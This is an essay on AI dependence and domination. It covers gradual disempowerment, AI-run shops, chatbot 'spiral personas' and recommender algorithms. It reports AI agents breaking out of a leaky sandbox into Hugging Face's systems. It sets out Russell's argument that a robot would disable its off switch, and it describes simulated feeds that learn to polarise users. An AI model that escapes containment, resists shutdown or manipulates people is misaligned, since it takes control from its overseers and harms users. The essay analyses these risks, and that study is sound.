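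Pettit calls power arbitrary unless the people under it control it. In this book, Lovett requires only that effective, publicly known rules constrain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The other groups get no say in the rules, but Lovett thinks they suffer less domination because their rulers can no longer act on a whim. He accepted that even apartheid might cease to be domination if officials kept strictly to its rules, although it would still be oppressive. That is hard to believe of a system whose victims could not change any of its rules, and Pettit's definition avoids that conclusion. An AI company's binding terms of service would do a good deal to prevent domination on Lovett's account, but much less on Pettit's if users had no part in writing them.

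Lovett has since dropped the condition of unequal power in response to Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally good gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at any moment. On his revised view, two parties can dominate each other, so a balance of dependence like the one Butler described would not guarantee freedom. The 2010 conditions are still a useful checklist for the more common case of a large supplier and a small customer.

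Dependence alone is not enough for domination, as electricity shows. Most people in rich countries could not give it up without losing their lighting, their refrigerator and probably their job. But electricity, like the nurse's car, cannot dominate anyone, because nobody has a social relationship with it. The company that supplies it could, because it is an agent with far more power than a household, and few households can afford to leave the grid. In a well-regulated country, however, the company's power is not arbitrary. A regulator limits its prices, the law restricts when it can disconnect customers, and customers can appeal. If the company could cut off anyone who criticised its directors, it would dominate its customers, even though they needed electricity no more than before.

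Users of AI services have fewer protections of this kind. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and removed the menu that let people choose between models. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests that followed, found that users had no meaningful say in the decision. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI responded to the protests by restoring GPT-4o for paying users, though nothing obliged it to do so.

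OpenAI's power here was unequal and largely arbitrary, but users depended on GPT-4o to different degrees. Those who used it to tidy up their emails could switch to another chatbot in an afternoon, while those who loved its particular manner could not find that anywhere else. The same decision was therefore a nuisance for some users and closer to domination for others, though losing a favourite chatbot is much less serious than losing one of Pettit's basic liberties.

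### The gradual disempowerment argument

People as a whole have leverage over much larger things than software companies. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and businesses need workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this leverage without any AI rebelling and without anyone planning it. They don't use Emerson's theory, but his playground fits their argument well, with AI as the new child whom only the employer and the government get to know. They make six claims:

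1. Economies, states and cultures produce outcomes that suit people fairly well, but nothing about these systems guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems on their side partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
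4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US economic output at around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. People can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because customers have earned wages to spend. If AI does the work, they argue, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Firms and individuals who expect automation also invest less in human skills, which makes automation more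 likely. People may grow richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions or, in a worse outcome, AI systems may outbid them for land and energy.

States have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of ordinary taxpayers, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If taxes on AI companies brought in $95 of every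 $100, the same strike would cost it $5 at most, and with automated police it would have less to fear from a crowd.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and spread most ideas, that limit would no longer hold. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, which they acknowledge did little harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about it, their writing became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

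Many people would propose taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could shift the burden rather than remove it, because people would come to depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them for revenue. In Emerson's terms, both changes increase the state's power advantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including required human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because accepting any limit means giving up some profit or military strength, and rivals can gain by ignoring it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

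The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is probably too strong. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from oil and gas. Many governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. Laws, elections and habits can evidently last for decades after the economic need for people has gone. But Norway still relies on its workers, and pensioners have votes and working children, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed.

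### Objections and replies

The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether this is a separate danger. It treats the argument as a useful way of looking at the familiar dangers of AI systems that don't do what people want and small groups that use AI to seize power. To count as a separate danger, a scenario would have to avoid relying crucially on misaligned AI, leave all of humanity powerless instead of handing power to a few people, and be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. Its author had not heard of a scenario that met all three conditions. The author considered one version, in which AI is moderately misaligned but does not seek power, to be distinct and worth some thought, but not convincing.

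If everybody had a capable and loyal AI adviser, they could ask which laws and contracts would leave them powerless, and refuse to accept them. But many AI systems work for companies, ministries and armies, and an AI that does exactly what a company wants serves the public only as well as the company does. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could continue even if every AI did what its operator asked. Good advice doesn't remove rivalry either. Two hostile states might both know that they would be safer with people in command of their armies, and each might still automate for fear that the other will. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether shared problems get easier to solve when everyone is better advised, which nobody knows yet.

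The point about concentrated power is correct but incomplete. If a few people owned the AI systems that everyone else depended on, humanity as a whole would not have lost control, but most people would have. The conditions for domination would also be easier to meet, because identifiable people would be in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning shares in AI companies might not protect ordinary people. They cite an example from Beren Millidge, in which England's landed aristocrats held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only the milder half of the argument, that people could lose influence, since the aristocrats who lost it could still live very comfortably.

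Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding into catastrophe with no serious opposition, he argues, whereas people organise against technologies, and governments and movements change course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also expects major social conflict over AI, possibly well before the most advanced systems arrive.

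Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it might fail, because the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that cultural disempowerment keeps people from noticing it, because they judge changes by values that their culture gave them. If AI slowly altered those values, the result would look like a change in what people want. This could happen, but in its strong form the claim is almost impossible to test, because contented people would count as evidence for it. People also notice cultural change, as decades of complaints about television and social media show. The GPT-4o protesters noticed a change immediately and organised against it, though they were demanding the return of an AI. Jedlička's objection is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would go unopposed,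 but it does not show that the opposition would win.

### What keeps dependence from becoming domination

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) applies this to AI services and cites research on what makes leaving a platform expensive. Users who cannot take their data with them lose whatever they have invested in it, so they have less bargaining power when prices or services change. In the example of the small firm, a right to export its records in a usable form might cut its switching cost from $12,000 to $3,000. With a good alternative available, the seller's leverage would then fall from $2,000 a month to $1,250.

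Leaving a supplier also requires an alternative, so competition between suppliers matters. A good rival made the difference between $1,000 and $8,000 of leverage. But rivals help less if they all impose the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how the "labor republicans" of the nineteenth century argued that a wage worker could leave any particular boss but, without land or tools, had to find another. Likewise, if a firm can choose among five AI suppliers but all of them reserve the right to cut it off without giving a reason, switching would still leave it subject to that power. By contrast, in the gradual disempowerment argument, competition among the firms and states that use AI pushes people out of their jobs and offices.

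People who cannot realistically leave a service need ways to challenge its decisions, as electricity customers do. For an AI service, this could mean advance notice before the company withdraws a model, reasons when it closes an account, and an appeal to someone outside the company. These rights offer little protection if nobody can enforce them. A regulator will find it hard to threaten a company with closure if the regulator's office, courts and payment systems run on that company's AI.

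*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system and still be unable to stop it in practice, because it has no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover. It argues that the important question is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", regardless of people's formal rights.

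Retaining skill costs money every year, and the benefit is rarely visible. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. People who maintain abilities independent of AI are at a disadvantage in normal times, but only they reproduce during a failure that disables everyone who depends on AI. If such failures are rare relative to this disadvantage, selection favours more reliance. If there is any risk of failure, complete dependence is never the best strategy for growth, but people may retain too little independence to keep AI under control.

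A hospital faces a simpler version of the same choice. Suppose a team able to run the wards without AI costs $100,000 a year, and an AI outage without the team would cost $3 million. The team pays for itself if outages come more often than once in 30 years. If the AI improves until outages come once a century, the expected loss falls to $30,000 a year, and a hospital that considers only its budget will disband the team. But the team also allowed the hospital to refuse a supplier's demands, and the calculation leaves out that benefit. A government could require hospitals to keep such a team, just as many governments already require them to keep backup generators.

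## Ways people could come to serve an AI

People serve an AI only when what they do advances its ends. A hospital that cannot run without AI depends on it, but its nurses still work for the patients. People might serve an AI because someone forces, pays or persuades them, because they help without realising it, or because the economy has become organised around what AI needs. These five forms of service differ in how much domination or dependence they involve. In any of them, the AI may be a go-between for the company that owns it, and people may really be serving that company.

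### Forced labour

Forced labour is work that people do because someone would punish them for refusing. It always involves domination, since anyone who can punish a refusal at will has the unchecked power that Pettit describes. It doesn't have to involve dependence, since a kidnapped engineer, for example, may need nothing from the kidnappers except their release.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that orders an unemployed man to label images for an AI company 20 hours a week, and stops his payments if he refuses. Officials wrote the rule, but nobody looks at individual cases any more. The office dominates him because it could change the rule tomorrow, though he may feel that a machine is giving him orders. His work advances the office's ends and the company's. He would be labouring for the AI only if the software had aims of its own and the officials could no longer overrule it. The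 documented cases of people working for AI are much milder, and most involve wages or persuasion.

### Paid work

Paid work involves neither domination nor dependence if the worker could easily find a similar job and the law limits what the employer can do. AI agents have begun to hire people on roughly these terms. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Andon also has a café in Stockholm, whose agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

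People set Luna's goal and provided the money. Moneywise reports that Andon's founders told Luna to turn a profit, gave it a $100,000 budget and a leased shop, and kept the right to approve large purchases. Fortune adds that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. One of them, Felix Johnson, told reporters he was impressed by the interview and "a little jarred" to find that an AI had hired him.

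Luna's power over the staff was tested in August, when a worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, another employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had, because his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

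This is a hard case because the staff take instructions from an AI. But Andon gets the profit and has the final say over who keeps a job. Andon may also care more about attention than sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. The staff would be working for Luna itself if, for example, it had escaped Andon's control and was using the takings to rent its own servers, though even then the staff could quit.

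Online marketplaces offer shorter jobs. RentAHuman launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for tasks such as photographing a shopfront or collecting a parcel. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but there are far fewer tasks, and people seem to post most of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited the market at the end of May and found 779 listings that offered actual tasks, all but one on RentAHuman. More than half were already cancelled. Labels attributed 676 of the 779 to humans, 72 to agents or bots and 31 to "other". The 72 came from only 20 account names.

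These labels are weak evidence, whether they mark the poster as a human or an agent. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 listings from February were posted through software connections instead of the website, yet the platform labelled all 99 as human. A person can post through software too, so some of those labels may have been right. Even when an agent does post a task, a label cannot show who told it to or whose money it is spending.

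The listings from February had drawn 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, with a median pay of $25. By Emerson's rule, this competition gives whoever posts the tasks some power over people who rely on the work for a living, but much less over someone who picks up a job on a free afternoon.

### Unwitting service

Workers on RentAHuman know that they are working, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that they have no reliable way to tell whether a person, an agent or an automated script is employing them, and that they see the task but not its purpose. Yet about 31% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit asked workers to prove their own identity.

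Most unwitting service is more ordinary. A user may click the thumbs-up button to thank a chatbot for a good answer, and the developer may then use that click to train the next model. The user has done a little unpaid work for the company without meaning to. People who linger over a video do much the same for the owner of a feed.

It is hard to say whether anything is wrong with this. A shopper who buys oat milk also gives the supermarket a reason to order more, and nobody thinks the shopper has been exploited. Supplying data in this way involves neither domination nor dependence as long as people could find out about it and stop. If the company lied about what it did with the clicks, that would be interference in Pettit's sense, which includes misrepresentation. If people could not do their jobs without handing over the data, they would be dependent. In either case they would be serving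 the company, which can profit from the data even if the model has no desire for it.

### Persuaded service

Persuasion is the way an AI could most easily lead people to do something no company had asked for. The best-known evidence is Adele Lopez's study, published in September 2025, of what Lopez called "spiral personas". These are characters that appear in long conversations with chatbots, describe themselves as conscious, and keep returning to spirals, recursion and awakening.

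Lopez read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit and without using AI. A typical user announced that they had "awakened" their chatbot and began posting manifestos on its behalf. Over the following weeks, the chatbot's writing displaced the user's own. Many users then shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", which are files for reviving a particular character later. Some founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise that April. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

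Lopez logged 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The study has no control group and covers only people who posted in public, so it cannot show how often long conversations with a chatbot lead to this. Lopez also found few full transcripts, which makes it hard to tell how much of this the users had asked for. Some users started with a seed prompt they had found online. Lopez thought that most of the relationships harmed the user, chiefly by feeding false beliefs, but this is one person's judgement of other people's posts.

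Many of the personas used the word "ache" to describe having no existence between conversations. Lopez thought this might be a sign of real experience, since it is not a standard idea in human writing about AI. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, praises the cataloguing but rejects this inference. The shared wording would support it only if the models had arrived at the word independently, and they learned from largely the same text. Later models may also have trained on posts about the ache. The critic proposes asking neutral questions of models that predate the boom, to see whether they use the word unprompted.

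Lopez also treated the persona as the agent that pursues goals, and the language model as little more than its carrier. The critic replies that GPT-4o started most of the cases while other models mainly kept them going, which suggests that the model itself played a large part. The critic instead describes the user and persona as writing a story together that flatters them both, which seems closer to the evidence. If that is right, many of these users were advancing a shared fiction more than an AI's goals.

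Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has considered what Lopez's comparison with parasites would imply. He thinks the parasite would be the pattern of text that spreads between people and models, and the persona only a symptom. A persona could then be kind, and even sincere, while the pattern behind it did harm. Biologists expect the way a parasite spreads to affect how much it harms its host. A pattern that needs a devoted user to post for months does best if that user stays well, whereas one that spreads in a single burst can still succeed if it exhausts the user. Douglas therefore predicted that strains would develop that differed in how much harm they did, and wrote that it would count against his view if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

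Later evidence is more about the number of cases than their variety, and it suggests a decline. When Lopez went back to the original cases that December, only about half were still active. The moderator of a Reddit forum that used to receive many such posts had the impression that they had fallen by at least half. The decline followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, so the behavior of that one model may explain the episode better than natural selection does.

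GPT-4o was also the subject of the largest user campaign on behalf of a model. Protests in August 2025 led OpenAI to restore it within days. Lopez observed that some people in the spiral communities mourned it as a friend or lover, and worried that later models trained on accounts of the campaign could learn that the tactic works. But the protesters acted for their own reasons, because they liked the model and resented having no say. Viewers have fought for cancelled television series for similar reasons. Lopez's study does not show that GPT-4o organised the protesters. OpenAI has since retired the model again, so the campaign did not give it lasting protection.

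The hardest case is someone who becomes convinced after months of conversation that a chatbot is conscious, and gives up their evenings to campaign for its rights. People also join campaigns against factory farming after watching a film, and nobody would say they serve the animals. If the person has weighed the arguments and could change their mind, this is influence without domination or dependence. It comes closer to domination if the chatbot deceived them into believing it was conscious, and it involves dependence if they can no longer bear to be without the chatbot.

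### Structural service

People can also end up working for AI because the work is available and pays well. For example, in a town that has given most of its spare grid capacity to a data centre, an electrician who used to wire houses might now wire server halls for better pay. Nobody has forced or deceived her, and she may never use a chatbot. But half the town would be out of work if the data centre closed, so the council approves whatever the operator asks for.

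People have built much of the modern city for cars, but they don't usually say that they serve cars, because the roads take them where they want to go. The electrician's work likewise serves people as long as the servers do something useful for them. It would become service to AI if the servers' output went mostly to other AI systems and nobody could redirect it, which is roughly the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

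Structural service always involves dependence, but it involves domination only if someone can use that dependence unchecked. The data centre's owner, for example, would have that power if it could settle every council vote by threatening to leave.

### Would an AI want human workers?

Today, an AI would need people to get things done in the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars, moving objects and meeting other people in person. Nearly half the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit required someone to act in the physical world. Even a shop run by software needs shop assistants. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says this is because the staff "create warmth" in a way that a kiosk screen cannot.

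An AI also needs people for legal reasons. It cannot be party to a contract, so somebody else has to sign leases, employ staff and answer for them in court. It can only make payments from an account that a person or company has opened.

These needs might not last. Better robots would remove the first, and a change in the law could remove the others. Butler saw that machines would need people only until they could reproduce by themselves. An AI that could design, build and repair its own machines would have little use for human workers, who need sleep and take 20 years to raise. If it were hostile, it would probably displace people instead of putting them to work. Forced labour would make sense only while an AI was strong enough to command people but its robots were still too clumsy to replace them. That could happen, but the period might be short.

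Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that human work would become worthless. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected AIs and humans to be good at different things for the foreseeable future. Comparative advantage is a stronger claim, because it applies even if the AI is better at everything.

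Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or inspect 100 pipes in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect two pipes. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to inspect one pipe, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take. If the AI gives the person five reports for each pipe they inspect, both gain, even though the AI inspects pipes 50 times faster. In an hour, the person gets ten reports instead of one, and the AI gives up ten reports instead of 20 to have two pipes inspected.

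The argument is valid, but the gains from trade could be too small for people to live on. The argument depends on the AI's time being scarce, but an AI that can cheaply build another machine doesn't have to choose between writing reports and inspecting pipes. If a machine can inspect a pipe for one cent, a person who inspects two pipes an hour can't earn more than two cents an hour doing it. Horses could pull carts just as well after the tractor arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

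Comparative advantage also assumes that each side respects the other's property. People who owned land or power stations could live by renting them out, even if their labour was worth nothing. But a hostile AI might take the land and use it to run more machines. People would then need law and force to protect them, and trade theory assumes that both are already in place.

### Would an AI want power?

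An AI with no use for human workers might still want control over people, for instance to stop them from switching it off. Many researchers think people who fear this are confusing intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself, and that it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People associate intelligence with dominance because they descend from primates who used their intelligence to rise in the group. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

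Zador and LeCun support this with the example of another intelligent animal, the Asian elephant. Females live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates. The two researchers think this suggests that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. According to The Decoder, LeCun expects AI to surpass people in every domain and still remain subservient, because people would be the ones who want to be in charge.

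Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that AI does undergo selection, but that it resembles the breeding of dogs. Developers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive, and they mostly favour friendly and cooperative ones. This is a fair description of the market, but buyers can select only for traits they notice. For example, many people defended GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users.

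The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without an urge to dominate, because power helps with most goals. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, it has a 95% chance of succeeding if it leaves its off switch alone and a 100% chance if it disables the switch. It will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

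A designer can deduct points when the robot touches its off switch. Suppose the robot gets one point for fetching the coffee and loses 0.1 for touching the switch. If it has a 5% chance of being switched off, it scores 0.95 on average by leaving the switch alone and 0.90 by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone scores only 0.80, and the robot disables it again. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to get such safeguards right in a far more complicated system. Domingos is confident, since people set the goals and can check the results. But he also warns that AIs take instructions too literally, and advises against telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time no matter what.

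In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

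LeCun is probably right that the agents had no lust for power. But Russell's argument predicts this behavior even without one, since breaking into another company's systems was useful for a much narrower goal. The incident counts against the idea that an AI without ambition will stay where people put it. It doesn't show that better engineering would have failed, or that agents would go on from breaking into computers to ruling people.

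An ambitious owner could use an AI to dominate people even if the AI had no ambitions of its own. Domingos says the central worry is that the humans who control AI will misuse it, and Zador and LeCun expect that even in the worst case the robots would be under human command. A ruler with an obedient army of machines could force people to work, or stop needing their work at all.

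## How an engagement-maximising algorithm could learn to change its users

Stuart Russell, who came up with the coffee robot, makes a similar argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can do better by changing what people like, so that their clicks are easier to predict, than by showing them things they already like. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He holds such algorithms partly responsible for the return of fascism and the weakening of democracy, and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent one could do.

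The argument needs five premises:

1. Training rewards the algorithm for clicks.
2. Some kinds of people click more reliably than others.
3. The algorithm can turn people into the more reliable kind by choosing what they see.
4. Training gives it credit for the extra clicks that this brings later.
5. It can find this strategy among the many others it might learn.

The premise that the algorithm gets credit for later clicks is the easiest to overlook. Russell describes the algorithm as maximising click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. Taken literally, this scores one item at a time. An algorithm that maximised only that score would not give up a click today to gain several next month.

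Russell also says that the algorithm changes people's preferences, not just their habits. But it gets the same clicks from someone who has come to like chess as from someone who always liked it and has just discovered a chess channel, so maximising clicks doesn't favour one kind of change over the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has broad tastes and clicks on half the items a feed usually shows. The feed can also show a "shifting" item, perhaps a provocative video about one topic. The user clicks on it only 40% of the time, but each showing has a 20% chance of permanently narrowing their tastes, after which they click on 80% of what the feed shows.

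A short-horizon algorithm chooses whatever scores best on the next step. It never shows the shifting item, because that item scores 40% and the alternative scores 50%.

Long-horizon optimisation means choosing what scores best over many steps. Such an algorithm adds up expected future clicks, usually counting later ones for less. It does this by multiplying by a discount factor, γ, for each step into the future. If γ is 0.95, a click on the next item counts as 0.95 of a click now, and a click on the item after that counts as about 0.90. If the feed always shows the usual items, the user is worth

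0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10 clicks.

By the same formula, a user with narrow tastes is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.95) = 16 clicks. Let V be the value of a user with broad tastes if the feed keeps showing the shifting item until it works. The feed expects 0.4 clicks now. At the next step it has a 20% chance of having a user worth 16 and an 80% chance of being back where it started, so

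V = 0.4 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × V).

Solving this gives V = 3.44 / 0.24, or about 14.3 clicks. The shifting policy is therefore worth over 40% more than the usual one. The shift takes five showings on average, and the feed loses half a click in total over those showings.

The algorithm doesn't have to look very far ahead for this to pay. Showing the shifting item once costs 0.1 of a click. In return, the feed has a 20% chance of gaining 0.3 extra clicks at every later step, and those extra clicks are worth 0.3γ / (1 − γ) in total. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

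0.1 = 0.2 × 0.3γ / (1 − γ),

which gives γ = 0.625. With any higher discount factor, the algorithm does best by narrowing the user's tastes. At 0.625, a click three items ahead counts for only about a quarter of a click now, so planning a few items ahead is enough. The algorithm also needs no concept of taste. It only has to pick up that clicks tend to rise after it has shown certain items.

### Simulations of learning to change users

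The example shows that changing people can raise an algorithm's score, but not that a learning algorithm would discover this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when it would. They point out that a recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The second can happen if it changes people's interests or drives away those who are hard to predict. They call the incentive to use a strategy "hidden" if the strategy would raise the algorithm's score but the training method gives the algorithm no way to learn it. An algorithm that learns only from the next click has a hidden incentive to change people.

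Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test how well such incentives stay hidden. On each turn, the algorithm either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point on that turn and raises it by one point on the next. An algorithm that maximises only its score on the current turn should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always learned to do so.

The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained copies of the algorithm side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When there were many copies, the algorithm often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Copies that had cooperated on the previous turn were receiving the benefit when the outer loop compared scores, so they tended to survive.

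The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster and more accurately, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders whose predictions were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not find the strategy.

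Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied algorithms that do look ahead. They say an algorithm exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The long-horizon algorithm in the worked example meets this definition. If the shifting item never changed anyone's preferences, the algorithm would not have learned to show it, because people click on it only 40% of the time.

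Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each recommendation from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this rule loosely on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made some people more polarised.

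The feed learned through Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. It developed a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. It then recommended left-wing articles, which the user had become much more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

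A much cruder feed did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on tampering when a safer policy would have earned similar rewards. More hopefully, the result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing many clicks. The comparison is imperfect because the random stage would have polarised some users by accident.

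In each of these simulations, the researchers built in the power to change users. They found that an algorithm can learn to use this power when its training rewards the results. They could not show that real feeds have this power, which would require experiments on real users.

### Which changes are bad?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell (2022), propose a way to predict, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose, then use it to predict the new recommender's effects.

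They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check a prediction. In the simulation, users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so they were easier to please. Both long-horizon and short-horizon recommenders drew users away from their original preferences and towards one such set of preferences, but the long-horizon recommender did so more strongly. The model predicted users' preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules of the simulation.

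Carroll and colleagues then looked for a way to discourage harmful changes without having to define harm. They picked two "safe" reference points: the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the feed had chosen items at random. They trained recommenders to choose items that users would also have valued with those preferences. The table gives each recommender's average total scores.

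| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by starting preferences | Value judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained to stay near "safe" preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by showing people things they would not originally have valued. The safer version did far better on both other measures. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the ordinary version's, a reduction Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A company that depends on advertising might disagree, although the safer version was only 8% behind the short-horizon recommender.

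Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that neither reference point is a good definition of a harmless change. Someone who discovers opera at 40 and goes every month has moved a long way from their starting preferences, and most people would be pleased for them. A random feed isn't neutral either, since it would show betting videos to a recovering gambler as readily as to anyone else. The method treats both reference points as points where little is likely to go wrong, so it will penalise some good changes.

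Another approach is to remove the reward for changing people. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from rewarding an algorithm for keeping people as they are. People could still change their minds after hearing a good argument, but the algorithm would gain nothing by steering them. One of their methods moves each algorithm to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from the changes it causes goes to another algorithm. This worked well in the simple game but not in the simulated news service.

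A third proposal is to ask people which changes they would endorse, but their answers can depend on when they are asked. Suppose a man says in January that he doesn't want to become someone who watches political videos for three hours a day. By June he does, and says he is glad to be so well informed. If the platform counts his June answer, it rewards changes that are thorough enough to alter the answer too. Using his January answer instead may rule out good changes that he couldn't appreciate in advance, just as many people can't see the appeal of opera before they learn to enjoy it.

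Asking at both times would be safer, though it would still miss some good changes. It works best when people ask for the change themselves. If a user tells a feed to help them get into classical music and it changes their taste, that change is under their control, provided that they can also tell the feed to stop.

### Objections to Russell's argument

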